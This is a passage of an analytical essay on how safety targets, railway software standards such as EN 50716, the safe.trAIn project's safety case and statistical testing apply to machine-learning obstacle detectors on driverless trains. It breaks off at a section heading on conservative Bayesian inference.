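Such analyses are rarely precise. Under DIN VDE V 0831-103, a German pre-standard for them, analysts choose an accident category and use tables to rate the available safeguards, because the data for a full calculation don't exist. They classify speed only as low, medium or high. Analysts can probably use a method like this to distinguish SIL 1 from SIL 3, but a twofold difference in the result means little.

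The safe.trAIn project extended the work of Braband and colleagues and settled on a 1% probability of failure on demand, meaning that the detector may fail in one encounter out of 100. This target can't be compared with a SIL, which looks far stricter, until we know how often encounters happen.

Foreste and Viacava analysed the modules that drive the train, store its data and decide how to react to incidents. They left perception to a separate team, so their analysis gives no target for it. For each function, they started from the limits above and counted barriers, which are independent safeguards outside those modules. A barrier can be technical, such as the interlock that cuts traction while a door is open, or a member of staff who checks the train. It can also be a physical precondition for an accident. For example, a forgotten holding brake is harmless on level track. If a barrier fails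 to help only once in 100 cases, a limit of 10⁻⁹ relaxes to 10⁻⁷.

The table shows some of their results after this step. The bands in the last column follow their own conversion.

| Function | Tolerable failures per hour | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Emulate the driver's actions | 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| Obtain data about the line ahead | 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| Decide on an "evaluated" reaction to an incident | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
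| Regulate traction and braking | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Sound the horn and check that it worked | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| Monitor the fire alarm | 10⁻⁵ | Basic integrity |
| Decide on a "reflexive" reaction to an incident | None given | None given |

The missing figure matters because a reflexive reaction is presumably what makes the train brake at once for a person on the track. The analysis ties the evaluated reaction to the hazard of a train failing to give an audible warning. Detecting a person does not protect them unless the train also reacts, and Foreste and Viacava remark that detection and reaction are hard to separate in terms of safety.

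Such an analysis can most easily go wrong in counting barriers. The barriers listed for the horn include prompt braking when perception detects an obstacle, which is reasonable if the horn breaks. But whoever sets the target for perception can't also count the horn as a barrier, because a person whom perception misses won't trigger the horn.

The list also contains safeguards that nobody has built yet, and Foreste and Viacava stress that the design team must still confirm the barriers. Even so, the analysis already conflicts with the design. It puts braking control at SIL 2, while the specification requires basic integrity for every function of the driving module so that the module also works on GoA2 trains. The proposed solutions are to document overlooked barriers, add new ones, or let the reaction module supervise the driving module's more dangerous outputs. A safety target can therefore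 change the train's architecture, which is a good reason to settle it early.

### How the demand rate drives the result

Suppose a train meets a person on the track once in 1,000 hours and its detector just satisfies the safe.trAIn objective:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000\ \text{h}} \times 0.01 = 10^{-5}\ \text{dangerous misses per hour}$$

SIL 1 requires a rate below 10⁻⁵, so the result falls just outside it, in basic integrity. In a year, a fleet of 100 trains running 5,000 hours each would have 500 encounters and five misses.

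In the next table, only the line changes and the detector stays the same. The last column shows how good the detector would have to be to keep misses at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the regulation's starting limit for accidents that kill one person or a few.

| One person on the track every | Misses per hour at 1% | Band | Share it may miss to reach 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10⁻³ | Basic integrity | 1 in 1,000,000 |
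| 100 hours | 10⁻⁴ | Basic integrity | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ | Basic integrity, at the edge of SIL 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 hours | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 | 1 in 100 |

Much of the apparent disagreement between safe.trAIn and Braband and colleagues disappears once the encounter rate is taken into account. On a line where a train meets people once per 1,000 hours, a 1% objective is the same requirement as the upper limit of SIL 1. A 1% objective would meet SIL 3 only if a train met people less than once in 100,000 hours, or once in 20 years at 5,000 hours a year.

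A low rate of misses is not enough to justify a SIL for the detector. A SIL also depends on how well the detector was developed, and moving it to an emptier line can reduce the rate of misses without changing that.

Many people the detector misses survive because they hear the train and step aside. If nine in ten do, 10⁻⁵ misses per hour lead to 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour, and if 99 in 100 do, they lead to 10⁻⁷. If the railway counted people on the track with the fences in place, the demand rate already includes the fences' effect, and counting it again would make the line look safer than it is.

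The count also depends on how a demand is defined. Thomas and Conrad, following Braband and colleagues, want the system to recognise people who unintentionally appear in the space the train needs to pass or in the area where its suction could pull them in. Read literally, "unintentionally" excludes suicides. The suction area may include passengers who stand too close to the platform edge, which on a line with many stations could easily move a train from the third row of the table to the first.

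A target of missing at most 1% of people is also incomplete without a distance, a speed and a rule for which encounters count. A detector that finds 99% of people at 100 metres meets the target for a train at 40 km/h, which stops in about that distance. At 160 km/h, the same detector finds nearly everyone far too late. A person who jumps onto the track 30 metres ahead is not a fair test of any detector. Even with a complete target, a developer would still have to show by testing that the system meets it, and might need several detection channels to do so.

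### The human driver as the reference

Many people would find it natural to require that the detector be as good as a driver. Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*, work with a similar condition, that obstacle detection must not make railway traffic worse. As an argument for accepting a particular detector, the idea needs three premises:

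1. The risk with today's drivers is acceptable.
2. We know how often drivers fail.
3. A detector that fails no more often than a driver leaves the railway at least as safe.

Most of the published disagreement concerns the second premise. According to Thomas and Conrad, simple approaches assume that a person makes 10⁻³ errors per hour, or one every 1,000 hours. The detector, at the 10⁻⁵ misses per hour calculated above, would then seem 100 times better than the driver.

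That comparison is wrong, because most of a driver's errors would happen while nobody is on the track. Converting the error rate into a probability of failure on demand requires knowing how long each error lasts. If each error is a one-minute lapse of attention, the driver is inattentive for one minute in 60,000 and would overlook about one person in 60,000. Even if every lapse lasted an hour, the driver would overlook only one person in 1,000. On either assumption, a detector that misses one person in 100 is at least ten times worse than the driver. This is presumably why Thomas and Conrad say that the human error rate leads to comparatively high safety objectives.

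They contrast it with a finding by Lahneche and colleagues (2024) that drivers could avoid only about 30% of collisions even in good visibility. Almost any working detector would improve on that. Human performance can therefore justify a miss rate of 70% or 0.002%, depending on which figure is used as the reference.

The 30% includes the limits of the brakes and of human eyesight, while the 10⁻³ includes only mistakes. For example, a driver travelling at 160 km/h who sees a person 400 metres ahead will hit them without having made a mistake, because the train needs about 1.3 kilometres to stop. The 30% therefore does not justify letting a detector overlook 70% of the people it could have seen in time.

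In an invented example, 100 situations will end in a collision unless the train brakes, and an ideal driver can prevent 30 of them. A detector with the same range as the driver that misses 1% of people prevents 29.7. If a better sensor extends the range so that 40 collisions become preventable, a detector with the same miss rate prevents 39.6. The longer range therefore prevents 9.9 more collisions, while cutting the miss rate from 1% to 0.1% at the original range would prevent only about 0.3 more. On a slow line, where the train can stop for nearly everyone it detects, extra range would prevent few more collisions and the miss rate would matter more.

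A fair comparison would therefore count the collisions that a driver and a detector each avoid on the same line, at the same speed and in the same weather. There is little data on either. When Thomas and Conrad wrote, a working group in Germany was drafting DIN SPEC 91516, on human performance in the driving task as a basis for specifying AI. For detectors, *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) proposed a preliminary measure and called for developers to submit their results, so that outsiders could follow progress.

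### What drivers do besides looking out

Even perfect data on obstacle detection would not settle the third premise, because drivers do other things that keep a train safe. Hunter and colleagues interviewed eight British railway professionals, including drivers, route designers and union safety staff. Two of the safety staff explained that a driver has to know where signals and level crossings are, and how fast to enter a station, kilometres before reaching them. Learning a new route takes weeks or months of riding in the cab, followed by an exam. Drivers also stay in contact with the signaller and the guard, and may override either with good enough reason.

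*Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation (2025)*, from the same group in York, argues that images alone are not enough for driving decisions. The researchers recorded 25 runs on a simulated route into Newcastle and tried to predict the next use of the power or brake control. When they weighted the data according to the situation, such as cruising or braking for a lower speed limit, accuracy while cruising rose from 65–75% to about 80%. This is modest support for the argument, because a railway professional had tuned the weights by hand for the best results. The study also covered only train handling, and did not test whether context helps to detect people on the track.

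The objection is correct, but it doesn't mean that the detector needs a lower miss rate. ETCS already tells a train about speed limits and how far it may run, and Foreste and Viacava allow driverless operation only in ETCS modes. Other parts of the system can take over other duties. Still, a detector that detects obstacles as well as a driver doesn't guarantee that the train is as safe as before. If drivers now notice and report a sagging embankment or smoke from a passing train, somebody has to decide who will do that when they are gone.

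The interviewees came through ASLEF, the train drivers' union, which has an obvious interest in showing that drivers are hard to replace. One of the interviewees' examples weakens that case, though. At Stonehaven in Scotland in 2020, a train with a driver derailed on debris that had washed onto the line from a badly built drain. Hunter and colleagues think it would have been impractical to detect the rubble early. The obvious remedy was a properly built drain rather than a better driver or camera.

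The first premise is also less secure than it sounds. People may tolerate a mistake by a tired driver but not the same mistake by a machine. A technical reason to be stricter is that drivers lapse at different times, while every train in a fleet carries the same model. If a type of clothing causes one train to miss a person, it will cause all of them to. Even if the fleet's average miss rate equalled that of drivers, its misses would be concentrated on particular people, who would be unsafe in front of every train. I would give this more weight than public attitudes, which may change.

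### Braking when nothing is there

A detector that stopped the train for every shadow would miss nobody, but it would endanger passengers. Thomas and Conrad rightly include avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the safety goals, since hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor. The place where the train stops can also be dangerous. Foreste and Viacava discuss a European rule under which a train brakes ten seconds after a passenger pulls the alarm unless the driver acknowledges it. This is fine with a driver, who can set off again. A driverless train that followed the rule might stop in a tunnel with a fire on board if the control centre did not answer.

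Needless stops also make trains less reliable, and an interviewee in Hunter and colleagues' study pointed out that people who give up on trains will drive instead, which is riskier. This added risk is real but hard to attribute to any single stop.

Needless braking is difficult to avoid because people are rarely on the track. A detector that examines ten images a second processes 36 million in 1,000 hours, and in the example above only one person appears in that time. If a single image could trigger the brakes, one false alarm per 36 million images would cause as many needless stops as real ones. The developer can require detections in several consecutive images before the train brakes, but at 160 km/h the train travels 44 metres during each second of waiting.

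Developers usually set a confidence threshold that a detection must reach before the train brakes. Suppose that lowering it cuts the miss rate from 1% to 0.5% but raises needless stops from one in 1,000 hours to one in 100. For the fleet of 100 trains, misses would fall from 5 a year to 2.5, while needless stops would rise from 500 to 5,000. That is 1,800 extra emergency stops for each person no longer missed. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many passengers would be hurt in those stops and how many of the missed people would have stepped aside anyway. A gentler first response, such as sounding the horn or using the ordinary service brake, would improve the trade-off.

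The operator will learn about all 5,000 stops from passengers and timetable delays, but about very few of the misses. It will therefore face pressure in service to raise the threshold again, so the limit on misses needs to be in the safety case before anyone starts tuning the detector for punctuality.

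## Why software standards do not fit a trained model, and what one rail project could show instead

A limit on misses sets how good the obstacle detector has to be. Railway standards also prescribe how engineers must build its software, and a trained model has trouble meeting those requirements even before anyone measures its miss rate.

The standard in question is EN 50716. CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, published it in November 2023 to replace one standard for signalling software and another for software on board trains. According to the British edition, BSI's *Railway Applications* (2023), countries have until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards.

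### What EN 50716 requires

According to the introduction to EN 50716, there is no known way to prove that reasonably complex safety software is free of faults. Engineers can estimate from experience how often a relay will wear out, but a programming mistake is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. The standard therefore prescribes a way of working that becomes stricter as the consequences of a failure get worse. It has five levels, from basic integrity to SIL 4, though SIL 1 and SIL 2 require the same techniques, as do SIL 3 and SIL 4.

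Engineers work from the top down, first writing the requirements for the software, then designing its architecture, dividing it into components and writing the code. At each step somebody checks the result against the previous step, and documents link every requirement to its code and tests. The standard also has rules on who may check whose work.

Annex A ranks the permitted techniques by level. Its Table A.3, on software architecture, includes a row for artificial intelligence and machine learning, which Röhrig (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, reproduces. (This is the final report of the assessment company TÜV Rheinland on its part in the safe.trAIn project.)

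| Technique | Basic integrity | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | – | NR | NR | NR | NR |

The dash means no recommendation either way, and NR means "not recommended". The advice is long-standing. Milburn and Erskine (2019) noted that the general standard IEC 61508 was neutral about AI at SIL 1 and advised against it at higher levels, so the railway standard is slightly stricter.

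Röhrig writes that a developer may still use a trained model despite its "not recommended" entry in the table, but must justify this for the particular application. The justification must also cover the many other requirements for activities and documents that the model will fail. The developer can borrow measures from elsewhere, such as the road-vehicle specification ISO/PAS 8800, but must then show that they are effective enough for the SIL in question.

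Departing from the standard also has a legal consequence. The Czech database Information system Product regulation lists *EN 50716:2023* as a harmonised standard under the EU's rail interoperability directive. Authorities presume that a product built to such a standard meets the corresponding legal requirements. A developer who departs from it loses that presumption and has to show compliance another way.

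The row helps explain why AutomatedTrain's engineers planned no safety-relevant machine learning. It may also tempt a developer to claim only basic integrity, where the standard is neutral. But in the earlier example of one encounter per 1,000 hours, a detector that misses 1% of people would still exceed the regulation's starting limit by a factor of 100 without other safeguards.

### The draft amendment of 2026

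In April 2026 CENELEC circulated a draft amendment that rewrites the passages on AI but leaves the ratings in Table A.3 unchanged. It introduces no new technical requirements, according to both the text (iTeh Standards, *Railway Applications*) and the German project page (DIN, *Railway Applications*). The drafting committee's reason is that standards for verifying machine learning in safety-critical fields are still immature.

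Most of the new guidance concerns tools, such as a language model that an engineer might use to draft test cases or compare test results with expected ones. The draft recommends recording the versions of the models and data behind such a tool, and considering a local copy in case the supplier changes or withdraws it. It also clarifies that Table A.3 applies to the design of functions that run in service, not directly to support tools.

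A developer cannot use this clarification as a loophole, because although the software that trains a network is a support tool, the network it produces runs on the train. The tool also poses a risk. Röhrig points out that machine-learning tools often belong to class T3, whose errors can end up in the finished product, and that users cannot fully check what these tools produce.

For the trained model, the draft lists four challenges that nobody can yet be confident of solving. Engineers must ensure that the training data is complete and accurate enough, verify software whose structure they cannot analyse, and validate that the model has learned the right function. The fourth challenge covers both adversarial attacks, in which somebody alters an input to fool the model, and the model's lack of causal understanding.

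National committees had until 26 June 2026 to comment, and iTeh Standards lists April 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2023 text applies unchanged.

### Three mismatches

Thomas and Conrad, following Dmitriev and colleagues, identify three places where a trained model doesn't fit standards of this kind, which they call the traceability, coverage and verification issues.

Traceability means that an engineer can follow each requirement to the code that fulfils it. Suppose a train must sound its horn for anything on the track within 400 metres. A line in the program compares the distance with 400. If the railway changes the limit to 500 metres, an engineer can find that line, change it and repeat the tests linked to it. A requirement to detect crouching people can't be traced this way if the detector is a network with 20 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts,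 because no single weight detects crouching people. The developer can add pictures of crouching people and train the network again, but that also changes the weights it uses to find everyone else.

Standards usually require tests for every requirement and a check of coverage, the share of the code those tests execute, to assess how thorough the tests are. If a program has separate branches for day and night and is tested only by day, the coverage report shows that the night branch never ran. In a typical network, every image goes through the same multiplications and additions, whatever it contains. Many networks also have a step that replaces negative values with zero, but a single image normally produces both positive and negative values in a large layer, so it exercises both cases. One photograph of an empty track can therefore produce almost full coverage, even if no test includes a person.

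Verification includes human review of the design and the code. A reviewer who finds the rule "brake if the object is tall and moving" can object that an injured person may lie still. A network might have learned a similar rule because nearly everyone in its training images was walking. Nobody would notice this by reading the weights. A test with a motionless person would reveal it, but only if somebody thought of that test. Thomas and Conrad consider the verification objectives partly achievable because such tests are possible.

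Conventional software isn't provably free of faults either, but code review, tracing code to requirements and coverage reports can each reveal what the testers missed. With a trained model, nearly everything depends on the tests. Röhrig considers this a central difference and adds that tests of a complex system never cover every scenario.

### Dividing the domain into small pieces

Thomas and Conrad propose a partial fix based on an idea by Schleiss and colleagues. The developer divides the operational design domain (ODD) into many small domains and writes a requirement for each. One small domain might be "an adult lying between the rails at dusk, in light rain, 80 to 120 metres ahead on straight track". The developer can count the training images that match this description, test the detector under those conditions and record the result against the requirement.

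According to Thomas and Conrad, this would cover the requirements adequately. It would also reduce the traceability problem, by adding a level between "find people" and 20 million weights, and make verification by testing more detailed. They also suggest using explanation methods to identify which parts of the network are active in each small domain. This seems less promising, because the same weights probably contribute to thousands of small domains. If so, the trace would link every requirement to most of the network, which wouldn't help an engineer who wants to change a single requirement.

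The number of small domains also grows quickly. Four kinds of light, five of weather, three track layouts, six postures, four types of clothing and five distance bands give 7,200 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate in one combination is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 independent trials without a miss. Covering all 7,200 would take more than two million trials, and nearly all of them would have to be simulated.

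Even then, structural coverage remains unsolved. It is meant to find anything in the software that is not in the requirements, and Thomas and Conrad report that there is no generally accepted way to measure it for a trained model. For example, a network may have learned to ignore whatever lies in the shadow of a bridge, because those shadows were always empty in the training images. If no small domain mentions bridges, the detector can still pass all 7,200 sets of tests. In a conventional program, a rule for bridge shadows would be a separate branch, and the coverage report would show that the tests never reached it.

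Thomas and Conrad estimate that such measures, together with good training data, could bring a single trained component to basic integrity or perhaps an initial SIL. For anything higher, they think the rest of the system has to compensate for the component's errors.

### The argument that safe.trAIn built

The safe.trAIn project tried to argue, without relying on the software standard, that a trained obstacle detector was safe. Led by Siemens, it ran from January 2022 to March 2025 with 16 partners, including research institutes, standards bodies and three TÜV assessment companies. The European risk regulation and the railway standards EN 50126 and EN 50129 still applied to the train as a whole, because they set requirements for functions regardless of the technology.

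The detector had to find people on the track and heavy obstacles that could injure passengers. In a keynote in April 2025, Marc Zeller of Siemens explained how the project measured its target of a 1% probability of failure on demand. It treated this as the complement of recall, the share of real obstacles that a detector finds:

$$\text{probability of failure on demand} = 1 - \text{recall} = \frac{\text{missed}}{\text{found} + \text{missed}}$$

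A detector that misses five people out of 500 just meets the target. The formula works only if each item counted is a whole encounter. Suppose a train approaches 100 people, the camera takes 50 images of each, and the detector misses the person in 250 of the 5,000 images, so recall per image is 95%. The detector may still find everyone in time if it misses five images each of 50 people, but it fails in one encounter out of 20 if it misses all 50 images of five people. Zeller planned to evaluate recall on a set of scenarios, which avoids this problem, though the result then depends on who chooses the scenarios.

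The partners didn't fully agree on where the 1% came from. Zeller based it on the system being as good as a driver overall, and on the German risk study ATO-Risk with some further analysis. Röhrig considers that study only partly applicable because some of the barriers it counts rely on periodic checks. These checks can find a part that has broken since the last inspection, but they don't help much against an error the model has had since training.

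The safety argument had five parts, which the project called pillars:

1. *Processes.* The developers follow a process adapted to trained perception and deal with every known AI-specific weakness along the way.
2. *Redundancy.* Cameras and laser scanners feed several detectors, some trained and some conventional. The system combines their results and compares them with a map.
3. *Understanding.* Railway and AI experts examine whether the system gives the right answers for the right reasons.
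4. *Testing.* The developers use real and simulated data, the latter in a "virtual test field".
5. *Monitoring.* The train checks its own perception in service, for example by looking for out-of-distribution inputs.

The third part is the most unusual for a railway. One method computes a saliency map, which shows the parts of an image that most influenced the output, and measures how much those parts overlap with the actual track. Another tests whether the model has learned a human concept, such as "person" or "vehicle". In one test, the model had learned both as kinds of obstacle, with identical scores. The project concluded that the model was relying on a context common to both. This is slightly worrying because a detector that relies on a person's surroundings might fail when those surroundings are unusual. Zeller also acknowledged that there were no clear guidelines for interpreting such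 scores or setting thresholds.

He said the five parts can compensate for one another's weaknesses. This works when their weaknesses differ. However, if the ODD doesn't mention people lying down, the developers probably won't collect images of them, test scenarios involving them or look for the concept. Even if the developers follow the process correctly, only redundancy and monitoring might still catch the omission.

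### From a concern to a threshold

The first part rests on the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns, a method described in a paper of the same name (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines a concern as an underlying, AI-specific issue that may harm a system's safety. Developers select the concerns relevant to their system and divide each into concrete goals. For each goal, they write a requirement that can be verified with a yes-or-no answer. Then they measure, correct and measure again until the answer is yes.

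Schnitzer and colleagues demonstrate this on a track detector, a model that classifies each pixel in an image as track or not track. They measure its quality by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the true and predicted tracks divided by the number in at least one of them. If each track contains 1,000 pixels and they share 900, the IoU is 900/1,100, or 82%.

One concern is that the training labels may be wrong. For example, one person may mark only the metal rails and another the whole track bed. The goals are to have a sound labelling process, to check the labels and their effect on the model, and to find wrong labels automatically. The requirements include testing the labellers on the guidelines and having a person review more than a set percentage of the labels. The developers also train the same kind of model twice, once with accurate labels and once with deliberately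 damaged ones, and the difference in performance must stay below a threshold.

Another concern is the gap between synthetic and real images. Here a central requirement is

$$|\,\text{IoU}_{\text{real}} - \text{IoU}_{\text{synthetic}}\,| \le \varepsilon$$

where the team chooses $\varepsilon$ in advance. Because similar performance could be a coincidence of the data, a further requirement compares the activity inside the network for the two kinds of image.

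To test robustness, the developers alter real images to imitate dust on the lens, sensor noise, poor light or bad weather. The model must reach a set IoU for each condition. They also look for weaknesses that nobody had listed. Schnitzer and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks because the project's risk analysis rated them extremely unlikely, but the draft amendment to EN 50716 treats them as an unsolved challenge. A judgement about what attackers might intend seems a weak basis for thirty years of service.

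An invented example shows how a detector can meet a requirement without removing the concern. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 3 percentage points and one image in ten in each data set shows rain. On synthetic images, the model reaches an IoU of 90% in all weather. On real images, it reaches 90% in dry weather but only 70% in rain, for an average of 88%. The difference between the averages is 2 points, so the detector meets the requirement even though the simulation reproduces none of the effect of rain. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that the two data sets must contain similar proportions of weather conditions, but here the proportions match and the problem still does not show in the average.

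IoU can also hide errors at long range. On straight, level track, the width of the track in the image at a given distance and the height of the part beyond it are both inversely proportional to that distance, so the area of that part is inversely proportional to the distance squared. If the nearest visible track is 10 metres from the camera, the part beyond 100 metres occupies $(10/100)^2$, or 1%, of the track's pixels. A model that missed all the track beyond 100 metres could still score 99%, but a train at 160 km/h needs over a kilometre to stop. Separate thresholds for each distance would solve this, but someone has to realise they are needed.

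No formula connects these thresholds to the target of missing at most 1% of people. Zeller and Schnitzer write that it may be unclear how a concern affects the safety of the whole system, and leave the choice of thresholds to a team of railway, safety and AI experts. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fixed limits on a component can create false confidence.

### The 22 concerns and the four gaps

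The project's list had 22 concerns. The table groups them by what Zeller and Schnitzer reported about each.

| Concerns | Outcome in the project |
|---|---|
| Biased data; inaccurate labels; unrepresentative data; poor division into training and test data | Methods for checking the data |
| Over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness | Training curves, performance analyses, explanation methods and robustness tests |
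| Poor planning of performance requirements; poor documentation; untrustworthy data sources; poor understanding of the data; poor model design | Reviews and documents |
| Inadequate specification of the ODD | A process with several kinds of evidence |
| Too little transparency for those affected | Documentation and a user manual |
| Hardware problems; integration problems; problems with operational data | Tests on the real computer, established software practice, field tests or shadow mode |
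| Problems with synthetic data; unreliability in corner cases; uncertainty; data drift | Mitigation not demonstrated |
| Concept drift | Judged irrelevant, since people will not change during a train's lifetime |

The project therefore found methods for 17 concerns, though finding a method does not show that it worked. In a few cases, it is generous to say that the method addresses the concern. For example, a manual may explain to the operator how a model makes decisions, but it cannot make those decisions easier to predict.

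The project fell short on each of the four concerns in the second-last row for a different reason. For synthetic data, it had a theoretical argument and ways to measure the gap between synthetic and real data, but Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication showing that the gap was harmless. For corner cases, the developers would have needed to identify the rare, difficult situations in the ODD, show that the model copes with them, and reliably detect unfamiliar inputs in service. The project didn't address uncertainty. Methods for detecting drift existed, but nobody had applied them to this train.

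These gaps are only four out of 22, but they matter more than their number implies. People are so rarely on the track that a developer has few real examples and must simulate most dangerous encounters. If the developer can't show that simulated people resemble real ones, the tests in the virtual test field are much weaker evidence. A fairly good detector probably misses people mostly in corner cases, so leaving those cases unresolved also leaves much of the 1% unresolved.

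### The assessors' view

TÜV Rheinland examined the project's example safety case. Röhrig concludes that the detector did not yet perform well enough in the first tests for its intended use, and that the safety case was in many respects not yet convincing. He gives no detection rate. His criticisms include the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds, the subjective reading of saliency maps, and the doubtful size and representativeness of the tests. He attributes some of these shortcomings to limited resources and data. A lack of test data had delayed the whole project, and the final safety case was available only near the project's end.

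He also found it unclear whether combining the individual detectors improved the result. The project had considered using dissimilar channels but had not implemented them, which weakens the redundancy part of the argument. It also had not examined whether its machine-learning tools were trustworthy.

Röhrig still considers the general method promising and thinks developers mainly need to apply it more thoroughly and precisely. His company was a project partner and led the work on what the safety case should contain, so it had some interest in a favourable verdict on the method, which makes his criticism of the results more credible. Given that criticism, the German standards institute DIN seems to claim too much when it writes in its final report on the project that safe.trAIn created the prerequisites for deploying driverless regional trains. The project did produce a virtual test field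 and two specifications, one for terminology and one for describing an ODD, but a convincing safety case is surely a prerequisite too.

The project's most original result may be an extra section in the technical safety report that EN 50129 requires. Section 2 of that report demonstrates that the system works correctly, and section 3 covers what happens when something breaks. A trained model may miss a person even when nothing is broken, so the project added a "section 2½" for the uncertainties typical of such models, especially dangerous errors that developers had found in tests but could not remove.

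With ordinary safety software, one would expect the developer to correct a known dangerous error before release. With a trained model, the correction may cause other errors. For example, retraining on crouching people may make the model worse at finding people with umbrellas. Section 2½ at least brings such errors to the assessor's attention, but to make them acceptable the developer would still have to show that they are rare enough or restrict the train to conditions in which they don't matter.

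Röhrig says the assessor's job also shifts, from checking conformity with rules to making an expert judgement about one particular application, which depends heavily on the assessor's own competence. He sees no simple way to transfer the procedure to another system. A developer can check in advance whether a program follows the coding rules for SIL 2, but predicting whether a particular expert will accept a threshold is much harder.

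### Does a complete list make the train safe?

Zeller and Schnitzer write that, to demonstrate the safety of the detector, "we need to show that all AI Safety Concerns are sufficiently mitigated". Requiring this is mostly reasonable, but it would not be enough to demonstrate safety, even if the four gaps were closed.

Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that the list may be incomplete, and they recommend adding to it when a new application reveals further concerns. Röhrig's report suggests one candidate, errors in the training tools. The 22 entries omit these errors, but he wants tool qualification to be a fixed part of future safety arguments. Railways have always worked with hazard lists that nobody could prove complete, but those lists draw on many decades of accidents. The literature on AI concerns is only a few years old and comes largely from research rather than railway service.

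Small shortfalls can also add up. Suppose the track detector loses the track in 0.6% of encounters and the person detector misses the person in another 0.6%. Both rates are below a threshold of 1%, but if the train needs both detectors to work and they fail on different occasions, it fails in 1.2% of encounters and misses the overall target. Similarly, a model that copes with rain and dusk separately may not cope with rain at dusk.

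Finally, the concerns are known ways a model can go wrong, and avoiding them doesn't determine how good the model is. A team could label its data carefully, document every decision and train a robust model that still finds only 95% of people, because the camera's resolution is too low for the rest. Conversely, a detector that nobody can explain might find 99.9%. To know whether a detector misses fewer than one person in 100, the developer has to test it on enough people, in situations that resemble the line where the train will run.

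## What testing can and cannot show

A test is easiest to interpret when the detector misses nobody. A short calculation gives the number of encounters with people, or stand-ins for them, that such a test needs.

### The zero-failure test

A detector that misses a share $p$ of people finds one person with probability $1-p$, and $n$ people in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The test should be long enough that an inadequate detector is unlikely to get through it by luck. For a confidence $c$, the chance of such luck may be at most $1-c$, so the developer needs

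$$n = \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a component's miss rate is below 1% takes 299 independent encounters without a miss, since ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1. For any small miss rate $p$, the number needed at 95% confidence is close to $3/p$.

The 95% means that a detector which misses 1% of people or more would pass at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that the detector meets its target. A detector that misses only one person in 1,000 still has a 26% chance of failing, because the test allows no misses in 299 encounters. The developer can reduce this risk by using a longer test of 473 encounters that allows one miss, but has to choose it in advance, because extending the shorter test after a miss gives the detector a second chance to pass.

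### Why driving around takes too long

The same reasoning works for a rate per hour. If dangerous failures occur at a rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To support 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, the regulation's starting limit for accidents that kill one person or a few, the developer needs

$$T = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{10^{-7}} \approx 30\ \text{million hours}$$

without a failure. At 5,000 hours a year, that is 6,000 train-years. A fleet of 100 trains would need 60 years, and many of the trains would be scrap by then.

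Developers of driverless cars have the same problem. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes it to the rarity of dangerous events combined with the enormous variety of driving situations, which millions of miles on public roads have not exhausted. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calls attempts to guarantee safety by accumulating mileage "naive at best" and proposes a formal model of safe driving instead. The criticism is fair, but a formal model can't replace testing of an obstacle detector. Engineers can prove that a train will stop if it finds a person 1.3 kilometres away, but they can't prove that it will find the person. Accident statistics don't help before service begins either, because new technology has too little history, as the rail consultancy Acmena points out.

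Trains would spend most of the 30 million hours on empty track. If a train meets a person once in 1,000 hours, those hours include 30,000 encounters. The detector can then miss one person in 10,000 and stay within the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. A zero-failure test for that miss rate needs 29,956 encounters, close to the 30,000 above. Staging an encounter every ten minutes would cut the test to about 5,000 hours, or one train-year instead of 6,000. This saving depends on knowing how often people are on the track, and on the staged encounters being as difficult as real ones.

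### What the calculation assumes

The formula multiplies probabilities together, which is valid only if the encounters are independent. Successive video frames are not independent, since a detector that finds a person in one image will probably find them in the next. If 300 images without a miss come from approaches to six people, they should count as six encounters, which support only the claim that the miss rate is below 39%. Separate encounters can also be too similar to count as independent, and 299 runs past the same dummy, in the same jacket on the same afternoon, are close to one test repeated 299 times.

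Test encounters also have to resemble those on the line. They can be drawn from recordings of normal operation, but Sarkar and Czarnecki point out that these often contain only typical behaviour (*A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, 2019). For example, a railway that films its level crossings for a month will mostly record people who cross properly.

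A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. After retraining, the count starts again unless the developer can justify carrying some of it over. Testing several versions also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If a developer tests ten versions that each miss 1% of people, on 299 new encounters each, there is a 40% chance that at least one will miss nobody and pass. Reusing the same encounters is worse, because the developer learns from each failure what the next version must get right. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) therefore describes a lifecycle in which the team produces the verification data independently of the training data.

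Finally, test results depend on observers noticing the misses. If they catch only half, 299 encounters with no recorded misses support a miss rate of at most 2% rather than 1%, and it takes 598 such encounters to support 1%.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments for the British defence laboratory Dstl, would call these problems undercutting defeaters, which give reason to doubt a claim without showing it to be false. Their template adjusts the statistical confidence in a claim for such doubts. They admit that calculating the adjustment is still a research topic, but even rough numbers help to decide what to do next. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the test encounters did not resemble those on the line. Another 389 runs would raise the statistical confidence from 95% to 99.9% but would not reduce that larger doubt, so the developer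 would do better to spend the money finding out who walks on the track.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

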